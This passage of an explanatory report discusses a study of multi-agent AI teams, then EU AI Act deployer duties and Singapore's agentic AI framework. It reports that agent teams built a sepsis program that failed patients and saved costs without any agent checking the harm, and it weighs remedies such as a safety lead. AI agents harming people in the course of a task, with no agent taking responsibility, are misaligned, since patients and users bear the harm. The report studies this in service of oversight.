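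In another experiment, agents ranked news articles and had to balance page views against misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from the team's record on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams in various ways.

| Change to the team | Effect in the sepsis experiment |
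|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review of each agent's work by a partner, by its peers or by the manager | No reliable improvement, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| Telling every coding agent that it is personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Requiring coding agents to report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
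| A safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | Modest and uneven improvement |
| One coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file | Large improvement with some models, uneven with others |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | As safe as a single agent with all five models |

The safety document and the safety lead also worked best together in the news experiment, although with one model they closed only part of the gap.

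Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to correct it. On average, an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of ordinary teams' runs. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and correcting reduced that gap to about 4 points.

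This explanation is less certain than the finding that some remedies work. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, so the structures caused the differences in safety. But they only observed the testing and correcting, so some other cause that occurs alongside these behaviours could explain the differences. In the news experiment, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. The study also covers only one company's models.

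The teams that missed more patients also saved money, which was one of their targets, so a lower safety score was not simply an error. It is troubling, though, that many teams traded off deaths against costs without any agent checking what this meant for patients.

#### Whether a team of agents can have an institutional fault

These teams' failure closely resembles an institutional fault. Each coding agent could complete its own part properly while none checked the whole, much as the asylum in *Feutry* could let a patient escape without any one guard being identifiably at fault. Of the familiar remedies, making every agent responsible achieved little, but giving one agent both the job and the power to check the whole helped considerably.

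But the team of agents is not an organisation that can answer for its failures. A company decides how many agents there are, what each one does and which of them may talk to each other. The software that Srinivasan and colleagues used keeps all of this in a single settings file. Leaving out a safety lead is therefore a specific choice about the agents' instructions, and it counts as a design fault if it made the harm likely. Although the pattern of failure is institutional, engineers can repair it by changing the design, and they can check the repair by rerunning the team with one role changed.

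The company may also bear institutional fault. If it tested the model as a single agent and then deployed it in a team of nine without retesting it, its process for approving changes was too weak. The study suggests that the second test should cover the finished product as well as each agent's part, because the teams' failures often went unnoticed until somebody ran the whole program.

### What the EU and Singapore ask of deployers

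Few of these repairs are legal duties yet, but the EU's AI Act requires some of them for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months if they control them. The authority requirement matters most for institutional faults, because an overseer without authority may see a problem but be unable to stop the system.

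These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European trade body for the leasing industry. The law firm Cobalt says the EU delayed them because the technical standards and official guidance that companies need are not ready.

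Even then, many ordinary agents will not be subject to the duties. An agent that rejects job applicants will probably be classed as high-risk, but one that issues refunds for kettles or maintains a car rental company's database probably will not, however much damage it can do.

Singapore's framework for agents is already in use and is broader, covering every organisation that deploys agents there, including those that buy them from a supplier. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The government updated the framework on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

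Baker McKenzie lists the framework's four parts, under which organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and help end users act responsibly. Limiting an agent's access in advance prevents design faults, and meaningful accountability addresses institutional faults, so a deployer that followed the whole framework would have to work on both.

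A deployer could comply with either set of rules on paper and still have weak oversight. Article 26 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A company could appoint a trained overseer, give that person authority to stop any agent, and assign them 200 agents. A regulator could reply that this overseer lacks the necessary support, and a few drills in stopping agents would help to settle the argument.
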